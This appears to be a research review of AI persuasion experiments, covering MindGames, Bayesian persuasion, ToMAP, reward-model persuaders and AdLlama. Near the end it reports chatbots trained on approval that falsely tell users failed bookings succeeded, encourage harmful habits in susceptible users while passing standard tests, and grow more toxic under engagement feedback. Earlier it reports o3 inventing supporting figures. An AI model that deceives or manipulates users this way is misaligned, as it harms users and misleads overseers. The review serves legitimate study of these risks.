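Listeners differ in what they value and what they don't know, so the persuader can't win every game with the same facts. In the revealed version of the game, the persuader can see what the listener knows and values, and could win with a single message. In the hidden version, the persuader has to ask the listener for this information first.

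Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference. A persuader who states n facts at random, sometimes repeating one, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The probability is 2.5% with two facts, peaks at 7.5% with six, and falls to 3.4% with 12.

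### Persuading a rational bot

In the first of the 2026 study's three experiments, the listener was a bot. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and it believed whatever the persuader told it about the proposals. It changed its choice only when the facts it had favoured another proposal, so flattery, emotion and repetition had no effect. The persuaders were 124 people, whose games came from the 2025 study, and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that works through a problem in text before it answers. The people as a group played about 200 games in each version, as did o3.

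When the bot's knowledge and values were hidden from the persuader, people won 29% of their games and o3 won 6%, which was no better than chance. When the persuader could see them, o3 won 65% and people won 22%. A few people won every game, while others never won.

One published conversation shows how o3 lost. The model spent its first three messages praising proposal A for faster development and greater public trust. It then asked what the bot thought of these effects and learned that the bot disliked both. Next, it claimed that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as its other effects, although the game gives only the direction of each effect, not its size. The bot ignored the claim.

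In the 2025 study, Moore and colleagues found similar results with o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model. It won 78% of the revealed games, but in the hidden ones its success rate was 11 percentage points lower than people's. It stated an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, while people stated 0.5 and asked more questions. People's success rate in the hidden games also rose with the number of messages they sent, from 0% after one to 20% after three and 29% after eight. The AI systems did about equally well however many messages they sent, so they gained little from the bot's replies.

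### Persuading people

The second experiment used people instead of the bot as listeners. Each listener received a set of values to act on, such as liking safety and disliking fast development, and earned a $1 bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted those values. In the third experiment, listeners acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey, so a persuader could also win by changing what a listener cared about. Nobody told the listeners beforehand whether they were talking to a person or to o3.

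| Listener | Knowledge and values | Games o3 won | Games people won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person playing a role | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

When the listeners were people, o3 no longer did badly in the hidden games. In both experiments it won more of them than human persuaders did, though each difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10 and 0.58). In the revealed games, its lead over them was clear (p = 0.005 and 0.013).

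It managed this with very few questions. The next table gives the average number of questions about the listener's knowledge or values in each game, and the average number of facts about the proposals.

| Listener | Knowledge and values | Questions, o3 | Questions, people | Facts, o3 | Facts, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
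| Person playing a role | Hidden | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Person playing a role | Revealed | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 0.6 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.8 |

In the hidden role-play games, o3 averaged fewer than one question every two games and still won half the games. Human persuaders also asked far fewer questions than they had asked the bot, so they seem to have planned only when the game required it.

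Moore and colleagues then worked out what the bot would have chosen if it had heard the same facts as the human listeners. In the hidden role-play games, both o3 and the human persuaders would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time, so the right pair of facts was rarely what moved the human listeners. The researchers conclude that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind, and that o3 is good at this kind of persuasion.

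In the role-play games, the listeners' choices almost always suited their assigned values at least as well as the bot's would have, and in 19% of games they suited them better, so the listeners weren't simply making mistakes. But they seldom found the best proposal available, which earned an average bonus of nine cents.

### Whether o3 could not plan or did not ask

The claim that o3 lacks planning theory of mind depends on its 6% success rate against a bot that behaved unlike most people. The bot waited for the exact question before giving information, whereas people usually volunteer what is relevant, and language models learn from text written by people who do. The bot also favoured its first choice in a tie, when a person might give way because they had nothing to lose. GPT-4o, which classified the messages as containing facts or questions, also made mistakes. In a check of 74 messages,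 it missed 8 of the 34 in which a human rater found a fact. However, people beat the same bot much more often, so these problems can't fully explain o3's low score.

Variations on the game in the 2025 study help explain what went wrong. Moore and colleagues ran 20 hidden games of each. When they showed o1-preview an example of a successful game, it won 60%, compared with about 20% in the standard version. When they made it choose explicitly in each turn between asking a question and stating a fact, it won 80%, about as often as when it could see the bot's knowledge and values from the start. It could evidently use the answers once it had them, but a hint that asking might help was not enough.

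GPT-4o and two Llama models, which don't reason at length before answering, asked more questions in these variations but won no more often. A persuader has to get the information and then work out which facts to reveal, and models can fail at either step.

These results make it doubtful that o3's score reflects a lack of causal understanding. A system could understand how beliefs and wants produce choices and still tend to argue before asking questions. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that limits on memory or on planning several steps ahead could produce the same pattern. It is safer to conclude that o3, with ordinary instructions, didn't do the planning the hidden game requires.

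The scores are also weak evidence about AI systems in late 2026, since o3 is well behind current models. Progress on this task wasn't steady even among older models; o3 did worse in the hidden games than o1-preview had. A newer system that asked good questions would overturn the finding about AI's abilities, but not the finding that listeners changed their choices for a persuader that had hardly asked them anything.

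### What moved the human listeners

o3 may not have needed to ask listeners for information, because some volunteered it. For example, some asked which option would do most for the environment, and o3 could have used such remarks to plan. But the facts o3 gave would rarely have persuaded the bot, as they would have if o3 had used these remarks to choose the right ones.

However, that comparison detects only one kind of planning. The bot's values never change, so it can't respond to an argument that gives a listener a new reason to care about something. In one role-play game about school lunches, the listener preferred proposal A because it offered pupils more choice. o3 replied that too much choice leads children to pick less healthy food and throw more of it away, and the listener eventually chose proposal B. o3 was adjusting to what the listener had just said, but the transcript doesn't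 show whether it had planned any further ahead.

o3 also supported that argument with figures on wasted food that weren't among the facts in the game. In another conversation, it told a listener that an ocean energy scheme would spend 2% of its revenue on restoring kelp and coral, though the game said only whether each proposal would help or harm marine life. Some of o3's success with people may therefore have come from inventing convincing details. That takes no theory of mind, and it isn't rational persuasion either.

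Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding conversations with information, which resembles the explanation Hackenburg and colleagues favour for AI's lead over human experts. Moore and colleagues' data don't clearly support this. o3's messages averaged about 250 characters and people's about 90, but once the researchers controlled for who was persuading, longer messages were associated with less success in the role-play games, and stating more facts made no detectable difference. Because o3 wrote nearly all the long messages, it's hard to separate the effect of length from the effects of o3's other traits.

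### How reliable the numbers are

The most striking result, o3's 94%, comes from 18 games, of which it won 17. Its 43% in the corresponding hidden games comes from 23 games. If the games were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 74% to 99% for the first result and from 26% to 63% for the hidden games. They weren't fully independent, because one listener could play up to five games, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Human persuaders played 44 to 62 games in each version.

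The numbers are small partly because the researchers excluded every game in which the listener's first choice, before any message, didn't match her values. This removed 182 of the 366 completed role-play games and 224 of the 370 with people's own values, including three-quarters of those o3 played. The persuader can't have caused these mismatches. But people who choose against their apparent values are common, and the results may not apply to them.

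Moore and colleagues also analysed the data with those games put back. o3's lead over people in the revealed games remained, and its lead in the hidden games with people's own values became statistically significant. But the benefit to o3 of seeing those listeners' knowledge and values, 94% against 43% without the restored games, was no longer significant (p = 0.13). This analysis has its own weakness, because some listeners in the restored games may have preferred the persuader's proposal from the start. The experiment therefore leaves open how much o3 gains from information about a listener.

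The experiments also had no control group. The researchers compared persuaders' success rates with the 7.5% that random facts would achieve against the bot. But a listener who picked one of the three proposals at random would choose the persuader's 33% of the time, about as often as human persuaders won the role-play games. Without a control group, it is hard to say how persuasive anyone was in absolute terms. This doesn't affect the comparison between o3 and people, because the researchers assigned listeners to them at random.

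Unlike a persuader in MindGames, a campaigner for the 20 mph limit can usually mention six good arguments without any of them leading the listener to prefer a third option. Planning matters more where one fact can do lasting damage, as in a negotiation, or where the persuader has something to hide.

### Strategic disclosure

Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011, describes how a persuader should choose what to reveal. In the theory, the persuader doesn't lie, and the listener knows exactly what the persuader is doing.

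Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a 20 mph limit would reduce deaths in her town, and will support it if that chance reaches 50%. A campaign pays for a trial and commits itself to publishing the result. If the limit works, the trial always comes out in its favour. If it doesn't, the trial is loose enough to come out in its favour three times in seven. Then

P(favourable result) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

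P(limit works, given a favourable result) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A favourable result is just convincing enough to win the listener's support, so she supports the limit 60% of the time. With no trial she would never support it, and with a perfect trial she would support it 30% of the time. Revealing part of the truth therefore works better for the campaign than revealing all or none of it.

This cannot change the listener's average belief. A favourable result, which has a 60% chance, raises her belief to 50%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to zero, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, or 30%, where it began. The campaign gains only because her support depends on her belief crossing a threshold. If persuasion were measured by her rating of her belief on a scale from 0 to 100, the average effect would be zero.

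Timing also matters when the facts change and the listener acts repeatedly. In a model by the economist Jeffrey Ely, the persuader does best by saying nothing until the listener is about to stop doing what the persuader wants. From then on, releasing information only some of the time keeps her going for longer.

The theory assumes that the persuader already knows what the listener believes and wants, as in the revealed version of MindGames. But o3 and o1-preview did badly at finding this out.

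In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) based tests on this theory in which one language model tried to persuade another. The topics came from collections of human debates, and the simulated listener rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7. The best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved the listener by an average of 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three, compared with 0.06 and 0.62 for GPT-4o.

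The larger gain over three rounds might come from strategy or from having more time to argue. Cheng and You measured strategic disclosure by how similar a persuader's messages were to one another, and found that larger models varied their messages more as the conversation went on. But a persuader that raised a new argument each time would produce the same pattern without deliberately holding anything back. The average gains also fit the theory poorly, because a rational listener who knows that the persuader will argue for the claim regardless should discount what it says rather than move steadily toward the claim.

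They then trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many outputs and training makes the successful ones more likely, here those that moved the simulated listener. Over three rounds, the model's effect on that listener, also a Llama model, rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. Its effect also rose on two listeners not used in training, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 on a Mistral model and from 0.80 to 0.87 on a Qwen model. The choice of listener mattered far more than the training, since even the untrained persuader moved the Mistral model six times as far as the Llama one.

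None of this shows an effect on people. The 45 people Cheng and You recruited only read transcripts and judged whether the simulated listener had changed its mind in a reasonable way.

### Training a persuader to track objections

A persuader could also learn to keep track of what the listener believes. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) gave a small language model two aids for this. The model first lists objections the listener might have, three by default. A separate program then reads the conversation so far and estimates how strongly the listener holds each one. If a listener seemed to have accepted that slower traffic saves lives but still worried about journey times, the persuader could concentrate on journey times.

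ToMAP trains a persuader by reinforcement learning against a simulated listener. Training on whole conversations proved too difficult, so the reward depends only on how the listener's attitude changes after the next message. The persuader therefore learns to model the listener's beliefs but not to plan several replies ahead. This is closer to closed-loop correction with a better way to estimate what the listener believes.

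The table shows how many points, on a scale from 0 to 100, one version of the persuader moved three simulated listeners in three-turn conversations. The figures are averages over three sets of topics.

| Persuader | Qwen2.5 (the listener in training) | Llama 3.1 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Trained without the two aids | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Trained with them (ToMAP) | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |

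Tracking objections helped most against the listener the persuader had trained with. Against Llama 3.1, ToMAP did slightly worse than ordinary training. Against Phi-4, it did about as well as the untrained model, while ordinary training made the persuader worse. In a second version, which started from a different small model, ToMAP came out ahead against all three listeners. Across both versions, the aids added nearly 3 points on average to what training alone achieved.

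Knowing which objections the listener actually held helped more than having a list of possible ones. A persuader trained with only the list moved the Qwen listener by 11.9 points, less than one trained with no aids. A persuader given the listener's true attitudes, obtained by asking it after every turn, moved it by 19.4 points. ToMAP, which used fairly accurate estimates of those attitudes, moved it almost as much, by 19.2 points.

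The objections and estimates were of little use to models that hadn't trained with them. GPT-4o's effect on the same listener rose from 10.2 to 11.7 points when it received them, and the untrained small model gained nothing. Similarly, in the MindGames variations, some models asked more questions but couldn't use the answers to win.

Han and colleagues also extended the conversations to ten turns. The persuader with ordinary training stopped improving after about three turns and later declined, while ToMAP kept improving and finished 10.6 points ahead. Ordinary training had made the persuader repeat itself more, which may explain part of the difference. But variety alone doesn't seem to explain ToMAP's advantage, because the version with only the list of objections also avoided repetition and still did worse than ToMAP in the shorter conversations. The result suggests that a persuader can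 do well over a fairly long conversation by modeling the listener well and choosing one reply at a time.

Here too, all the listeners were language models. Human experts read 100 of the conversations and guessed the simulated listener's final attitude on a five-point scale. Their guesses matched the listener's own answer 78% of the time. This shows that the listener's ratings fitted what it had written, but not that the same arguments would persuade a person. In the results with Phi-4, training that made a persuader much more effective on one simulated listener made it less effective on another. People may differ from both models at least as much as the models differ from each other, so gains from training on a simulated listener may not carry over to people.

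## What experiments and feedback add

A persuader can avoid the gap between simulated listeners and real people by learning from people directly. It can try several messages, measure the results and keep whatever works best, even if nobody can explain why. On this view, testing can replace a model of the listener. For example, a campaign can test ten leaflets on voters instead of relying on campaign professionals, who are no better than laypeople at predicting which messages will persuade.

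An organisation can use results to choose among finished messages, or to show the leading version to more people while a test is still running. It can also train an AI system on measured reactions, or give a system already in use the results of its earlier output so that it can revise that output. All of these methods need a measurable result, and most need a great many people.

### Choosing among finished messages

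Suppose listeners' final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and an A/B test compares two leaflets. The campaign wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. Each leaflet then needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / d²

readers. That is about 9,800 people per leaflet for a 1-point difference and about 390 for a 5-point difference. Asking for a rating beforehand reduces these numbers. If the ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the 1-point test needs about 3,500 people per leaflet.

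However, a campaign doesn't have to prove which leaflet is better. It only has to choose one. Suppose it has ten, and their true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The earlier formula for choosing by forecasts, 1.54 × r × s, also works with test results in place of forecasts. A campaign that knew the effects exactly would have r = 1 and gain about 1.5 points over choosing at random. In a real test, chance adds noise to every measured effect. If only a quarter of the variation among the measured effects is real, their correlation with the true effects is √0.25 = 0.5, and the gain is

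1.54 × 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.8 points

The table shows how the gain depends on the number of readers, without any adjustment for earlier ratings.

| Readers per leaflet | Share of measured variation that is real | Gain from choosing the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 0.4 points |
| 208 | 25% | 0.8 points |
| 625 | 50% | 1.1 points |
| 1,875 | 75% | 1.3 points |
| 9,800 | 94% | 1.5 points |

A test on about 2,100 people would therefore achieve half the possible gain, although it would rarely prove that any leaflet was better than another. It would also exaggerate the winner's advantage. With 208 readers per leaflet, the winner would typically score 3.1 points above the average, but only 0.8 points of that would be real. The campaign would have to test the winner on new people to measure its true effect.

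An AI system can write a hundred leaflets as easily as ten, but testing more leaflets doesn't help if the number of readers stays the same. With 2,080 people spread over a hundred leaflets, each leaflet gets about 21 readers, and only 3% of the measured variation between leaflets reflects real differences. The gain falls to about 0.45 points, even though the best of a hundred leaflets is actually better than the best of ten. Using a language model's forecasts to discard weak leaflets before testing the rest on people could help.

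Political campaigns already run tests of this kind, and Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) drew on a large archive of them for *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. How much a test helps depends on how much the messages differ in their effects. If the ten leaflets' true effects varied by 3 points instead of 1, knowing those effects perfectly would add 4.6 points. If they hardly varied, the campaign would do about as well picking one at random.

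### Sending more people to the leading version

An ordinary A/B test shows the weaker version to half the audience until the test ends. An adaptive test uses the results as they come in to send more people to whichever version is ahead.

Suppose a campaign shows a petition to 20,000 people, and 6% would sign after reading version A and 5% after version B. An even split produces 1,100 signatures. An adaptive test might split the first 4,000 people evenly, then show the leading version to 90% of the rest. A leads after the first 4,000 about 92% of the time, and the expected total is about 1,150 signatures. Showing everyone version A would have produced 1,200, so the adaptive test recovers about half of the 100 signatures that the even split loses. The 10% who still see the other version give the campaign a chance to notice if it has chosen the wrong version.

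Advertising platforms do something similar. On Facebook, an advertiser can supply up to five versions of an advertisement's text, and Meta's delivery system favours those that perform best (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*).

Adaptive tests need results quickly. The system can use a click within seconds to choose which version to show next, but a vote months later comes too late for that. Early results can also mislead. If retired people read the petition in the morning and commuters read it in the evening, a version that suits retired people will be ahead by noon, and the system will show it to commuters. Because few people see the losing version, the campaign also learns less about how much worse it was.

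### Why a crowd's reactions say little about one listener

Both methods find the message with the best average effect. This works for a crowd because individual differences mostly cancel out, but with a single listener there is nothing to offset them, so the message that does best on average may annoy that person.

Testing messages on her alone is hardly possible. The earlier estimate for survey questions was that chance gives a single person's ratings a variance of about 150. With that much noise, detecting a 5-point difference between two messages would take

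2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 150 / 5² ≈ 94

conversations for each message, and she would have to forget every conversation before the next one began.

A persuader can estimate how one person will react by grouping her with similar people, as Tappin and colleagues did when they chose advertisements by a characteristic such as political party. But the more closely the group resembles her, the fewer people it contains. Her own replies show what she thinks now, but not how she would have reacted to a different message.

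### Training on measured changes of opinion

Developers can also train a system on results, so that it applies what it has learned to new people and subjects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, tested how much this adds. It covers three experiments run in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. In total, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, which brings the paper's participant count to 76,977. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Most of the control group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic, such as cats or working from home.

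Conversation itself made a difference. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points further. For the larger GPT-4.5, the message was worth 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation, but in far smaller experiments. (Roughly two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.)

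#### Larger models and better training

The researchers first tested whether larger models persuade better, measuring size by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Across all the models, ten times the compute was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasive effect. The relationship was similar among open models that the researchers had given identical further training, so it probably reflects size.

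Among models that companies had trained further by their own undisclosed methods, size was a poor guide.

| Model | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 points |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 points |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 points |

GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were probably several times larger than GPT-4o. In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o beat the older one by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points that the researchers' trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. That is the most likely explanation, since the two versions are probably the same size, but OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, and it may not have been trying to make the model persuasive.

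The researchers then trained models for persuasion in two ways. One was to have open models imitate successful conversations from the first experiment. They selected the quarter in which listeners had moved furthest beyond what their background and starting views would predict, and trained the models on about 9,000 of these. This added only 0.3 points, which may be chance (p = 0.23).

Noise may explain why imitation helped so little. A conversation can end in a large change because the persuader argued well, or because the listener was about to change her mind anyway. Suppose unexplained changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, and differences in the persuader's writing account for a standard deviation of only 3. The top quarter of conversations would then show changes about 25 points above average, but the writing would account for only 0.6 of those points, so a model that imitated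 these conversations would be copying writing only slightly more persuasive than average.

#### A reward model for persuasion

The other method was a reward model, which scores possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be. The researchers made one from GPT-4o, using 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off at successive points and trained the model to predict, from the text so far, how much the listener would change by the end. In later experiments, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the listener saw only the one with the highest score.

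This is selection by results, but it also produces a model of listeners. For about half of the training conversations, GPT-4o also received the listener's starting views and background. It learned to forecast how people react to arguments from thousands of conversations, without anybody telling it how they react. The persuader doesn't have to plan several replies ahead, because it chooses each reply using a forecast that extends to the end of the conversation.

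Open models moved people by 7.3 points without the reward model and by 2.3 points more with it. Llama 3.1 8B, small enough to run on a laptop, rose from roughly 6 points to 9 and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore have had a model as persuasive as a leading commercial one from the previous summer, provided it could get the data for the reward model.

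The commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points on top of 9.8, and in one of the two experiments they gained nothing. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for choosing among them to matter.

Even the gain of 2.3 points implies that each choice did little. If the gains simply added up over seven turns, each choice was worth about a third of a point. The best of 12 drafts typically lies 1.6 standard deviations above the average, so the formula used for the leaflets gives

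r × s ≈ 0.33 / 1.6 ≈ 0.2

where s is how much the drafts truly differed in effect and r is the correlation between the reward model's scores and those effects. Either the drafts differed by only a fraction of a point, or the reward model could barely tell the good ones from the bad. A persuader could do better with more varied drafts. In these experiments, all the drafts for a reply followed the same instructions, and the researchers expect that choosing among drafts written under different instructions would work better.

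Personal information added less than the reward model did. The researchers gave some persuaders the listener's starting rating and reasons for it. In the later experiments, they also used details such as age, party and trust in AI, both in training and when choosing replies. Across these methods, personalisation added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no single method added more than 1 point. The experiments had enough participants to show that the gain is real but small. Such a small gain suggests that these listeners mostly responded to the same arguments.

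#### Facts and their accuracy

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers randomly assigned each persuader one of eight instructions, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which means drawing out the listener's views before arguing. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing were less effective than that basic instruction.

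The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that raised claim density also tended to raise the persuasive effect, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in effects across all versions of the persuader, and 75% among the commercial models. This is the main evidence for the view that AI persuades by supplying more information.

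However, it doesn't show that making more claims is what persuades people. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and a model that concentrates on evidence may also sound more expert or organise its case better. The number of claims also can't explain most of the reward model's effect. The reward model raised the number of claims in the open models' conversations by only 1.15. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the extra 2.3 points. The reward model must also have selected for something else, perhaps better claims or a better answer to the listener's last objection.

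A search-enabled version of GPT-4o checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. On a sample, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2 percentage points, while imitation, which barely affected persuasion, raised it by 5.

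Making false claims doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Among versions of the persuader that made the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were never more persuasive, and in some of the data they were less so. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that models run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. The newer GPT-4o's results are consistent with this. Under the factual instructions, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, roughly 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, about 2 of them inaccurate.

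The researchers estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining everything that worked. Picking the best of many results exaggerates the effect, so they predicted the best combinations from one part of the data and measured their effect in another. The 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was 26.1 points. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate.

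All of these results come from paid participants. Outside a survey, few people may want to spend nine minutes discussing tax policy with an AI that repeatedly cites evidence, so AISI calls the real-world effect uncertain.

### Learning from advertising clicks

Meta has trained a language model on the behaviour of people who weren't taking part in a study at all. Advertisers on Facebook often run several texts with the same image, title and targeting. Jiang and colleagues, who worked at Meta, took pairs of such texts, noted which had drawn more clicks per view, and trained a reward model to predict the winner. It gives each text a score, and if two texts score a and b, the predicted chance that the first draws more clicks is

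1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% with a one-point lead. The researchers also trained a model to predict the click rate itself, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, which an ad writer needs to do.

They then trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning to write texts that maximise

predicted score − β × distance from the original model − α × length

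where β and α set the size of the two penalties. The first penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to fool the reward model. The second is there because the model otherwise tended to write too much.

The researchers tested the resulting model, AdLlama, for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers. Half could use AdLlama to suggest variations on their own text, and the other half could use an earlier model that imitated well-written advertisements. The AdLlama group got 6.7% more clicks per view than the other group (about 3.3% compared with 3.1%). The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

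About two more people clicked for every 1,000 who saw an advertisement. That increase is worth a great deal to a company that shows billions of advertisements, though no viewer would notice it. AdLlama had no information about any of the viewers.

Better writing may not explain all of the gain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations. Because Meta's delivery system favours whichever variation does best, having more of them would raise the click rate somewhat even if the writing were no better. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of better writing from the effect of more variations. It also tested AdLlama only against another AI system, so it can't show how AdLlama's texts compare with what advertisers write unaided.

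AdLlama was trained on past advertisements only once. Jiang and colleagues suggest also training it on the results of its own texts, so that it could try new styles and keep up with changing tastes. They think the same method could improve customer service chatbots, vaccination campaigns and any other text whose results an organisation can measure.

### When the signal isn't the persuasion wanted

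Most advertisers want sales, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are only a stand-in for them. They used clicks because purchases are rare, which makes purchase data much noisier. Anyone who wants to change opinions but measures something easier is also relying on a stand-in.

Suppose ten headlines about the 20 mph limit differ in the strength of their argument, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and in sensationalism, with a standard deviation of 3. The two are unrelated, and each point of either adds equally to a headline's clicks. The most clicked headline will then lie on average

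- 1.54 × 1² / √(1² + 3²) ≈ 0.5 points above the average in argument, and
- 1.54 × 3² / √(1² + 3²) ≈ 4.4 points above it in sensationalism.

If each point of sensationalism lowers support by 0.2 points because readers feel cheated, choosing by clicks changes support by 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 points. The campaign would have done better to pick a headline at random. Testing on more people doesn't solve this, because a larger test only identifies the most clicked headline more reliably.

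Approval is another attractive signal because companies can collect it for free from the thumbs-up button in a chat. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from approval, using language models to simulate users. Over several rounds, training made the chatbot's replies more like those that had earned approval and less like those that hadn't.

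In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but its booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error. After training, the chatbot often told them that the booking had succeeded, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, and the chatbot learned to give it. The original model had been through safety training and rarely did such things, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of this later training.

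The researchers then made only some of the users easy to win over in this way. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This also happened when the text did not describe these users as gullible.

The chatbot learned in training to treat susceptible users differently, even though this gained it very little extra approval. In a simplified version, the 2% of users who are susceptible approve only of encouragement, and everyone else approves only of sensible advice. A chatbot that always gives sensible advice wins approval from 98% of users, and one that treats the two groups differently wins approval from all of them.

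Selecting replies by their results can therefore involve modelling the listener, because feedback can teach a system to tell listeners apart when they reward different replies. This is consistent with the small effect of personalisation in the *Science* study, where most people seem to have responded to the same arguments, whereas Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to want opposite things.

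The chatbot also barely had to plan ahead, since the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues expected training over longer conversations to make manipulation worse, but training over as many as ten steps didn't significantly increase it. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result doesn't show whether planning further ahead would help a better-trained system manipulate more effectively.

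Two safeguards worked only in part. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it supplied up to three-quarters of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. But in the booking task, it taught the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and instead steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language often found nothing wrong with the trained chatbots. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbots' scores were the same as before training.

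These experiments used only simulated users, so they can't show how often such training would produce manipulation in practice. Real people who are easily led may also be harder to recognise than simulated ones. But a thumbs-up from a real user has the same weakness as one from a simulated user, because the user gives it before finding out that she has no ticket.

### Feedback without training

A system can also respond to feedback while it is in use, without any change to the model. If it can read its earlier posts and see how well they did, it can use those results to write the next one. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, calls the harmful version of this in-context reward hacking, in which the system gets better at its stated goal while causing side effects its operator didn't want.

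In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote Twitter posts about 100 news stories in the style of various news organisations. GPT-3.5 judged whether each new post was more engaging than the previous one, and GPT-4 then saw the winner and had to write a more engaging post. Over about ten rounds, the posts became more engaging by this measure and more toxic, according to software that detects abusive language. In one example, a sympathetic post about a deadly crowd crush in Seoul became an attack on the country's leaders and warned that the reader's city could be next.

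Pan repeated the experiment with three sizes of Claude 3, and the problem was worse in the larger models. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxic posts reduced the rise in toxicity but did not stop it. When four copies of GPT-4 competed for engagement, both engagement and toxicity rose again.

These models are old, and GPT-3.5 stood in for the audience. Real readers might tire of outrage sooner. Some of the escalation may also come from the request, since a writer who has to outdo the last version ten times in a row will probably exaggerate even without feedback. But Pan notes that feedback loops later caused misbehaviour in deployed systems, including xAI's Grok.

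Tests before release can miss the problem because the model doesn't change. A single post from GPT-4 would look harmless, so Pan recommends testing systems over many rounds of feedback. Because the model stays the same, an operator who notices the problem can also clear the record of earlier posts and start again, which is much easier than removing a habit learned in training.

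## AI compared with human persuaders

For several years, AI systems and human persuaders seemed about equally effective at changing minds. Then, in experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people that Hackenburg and colleagues tested them against. The AI systems lost their advantage only when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as a person, which suggests that the advantage did not come from understanding their audience better.

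### From single messages to conversations

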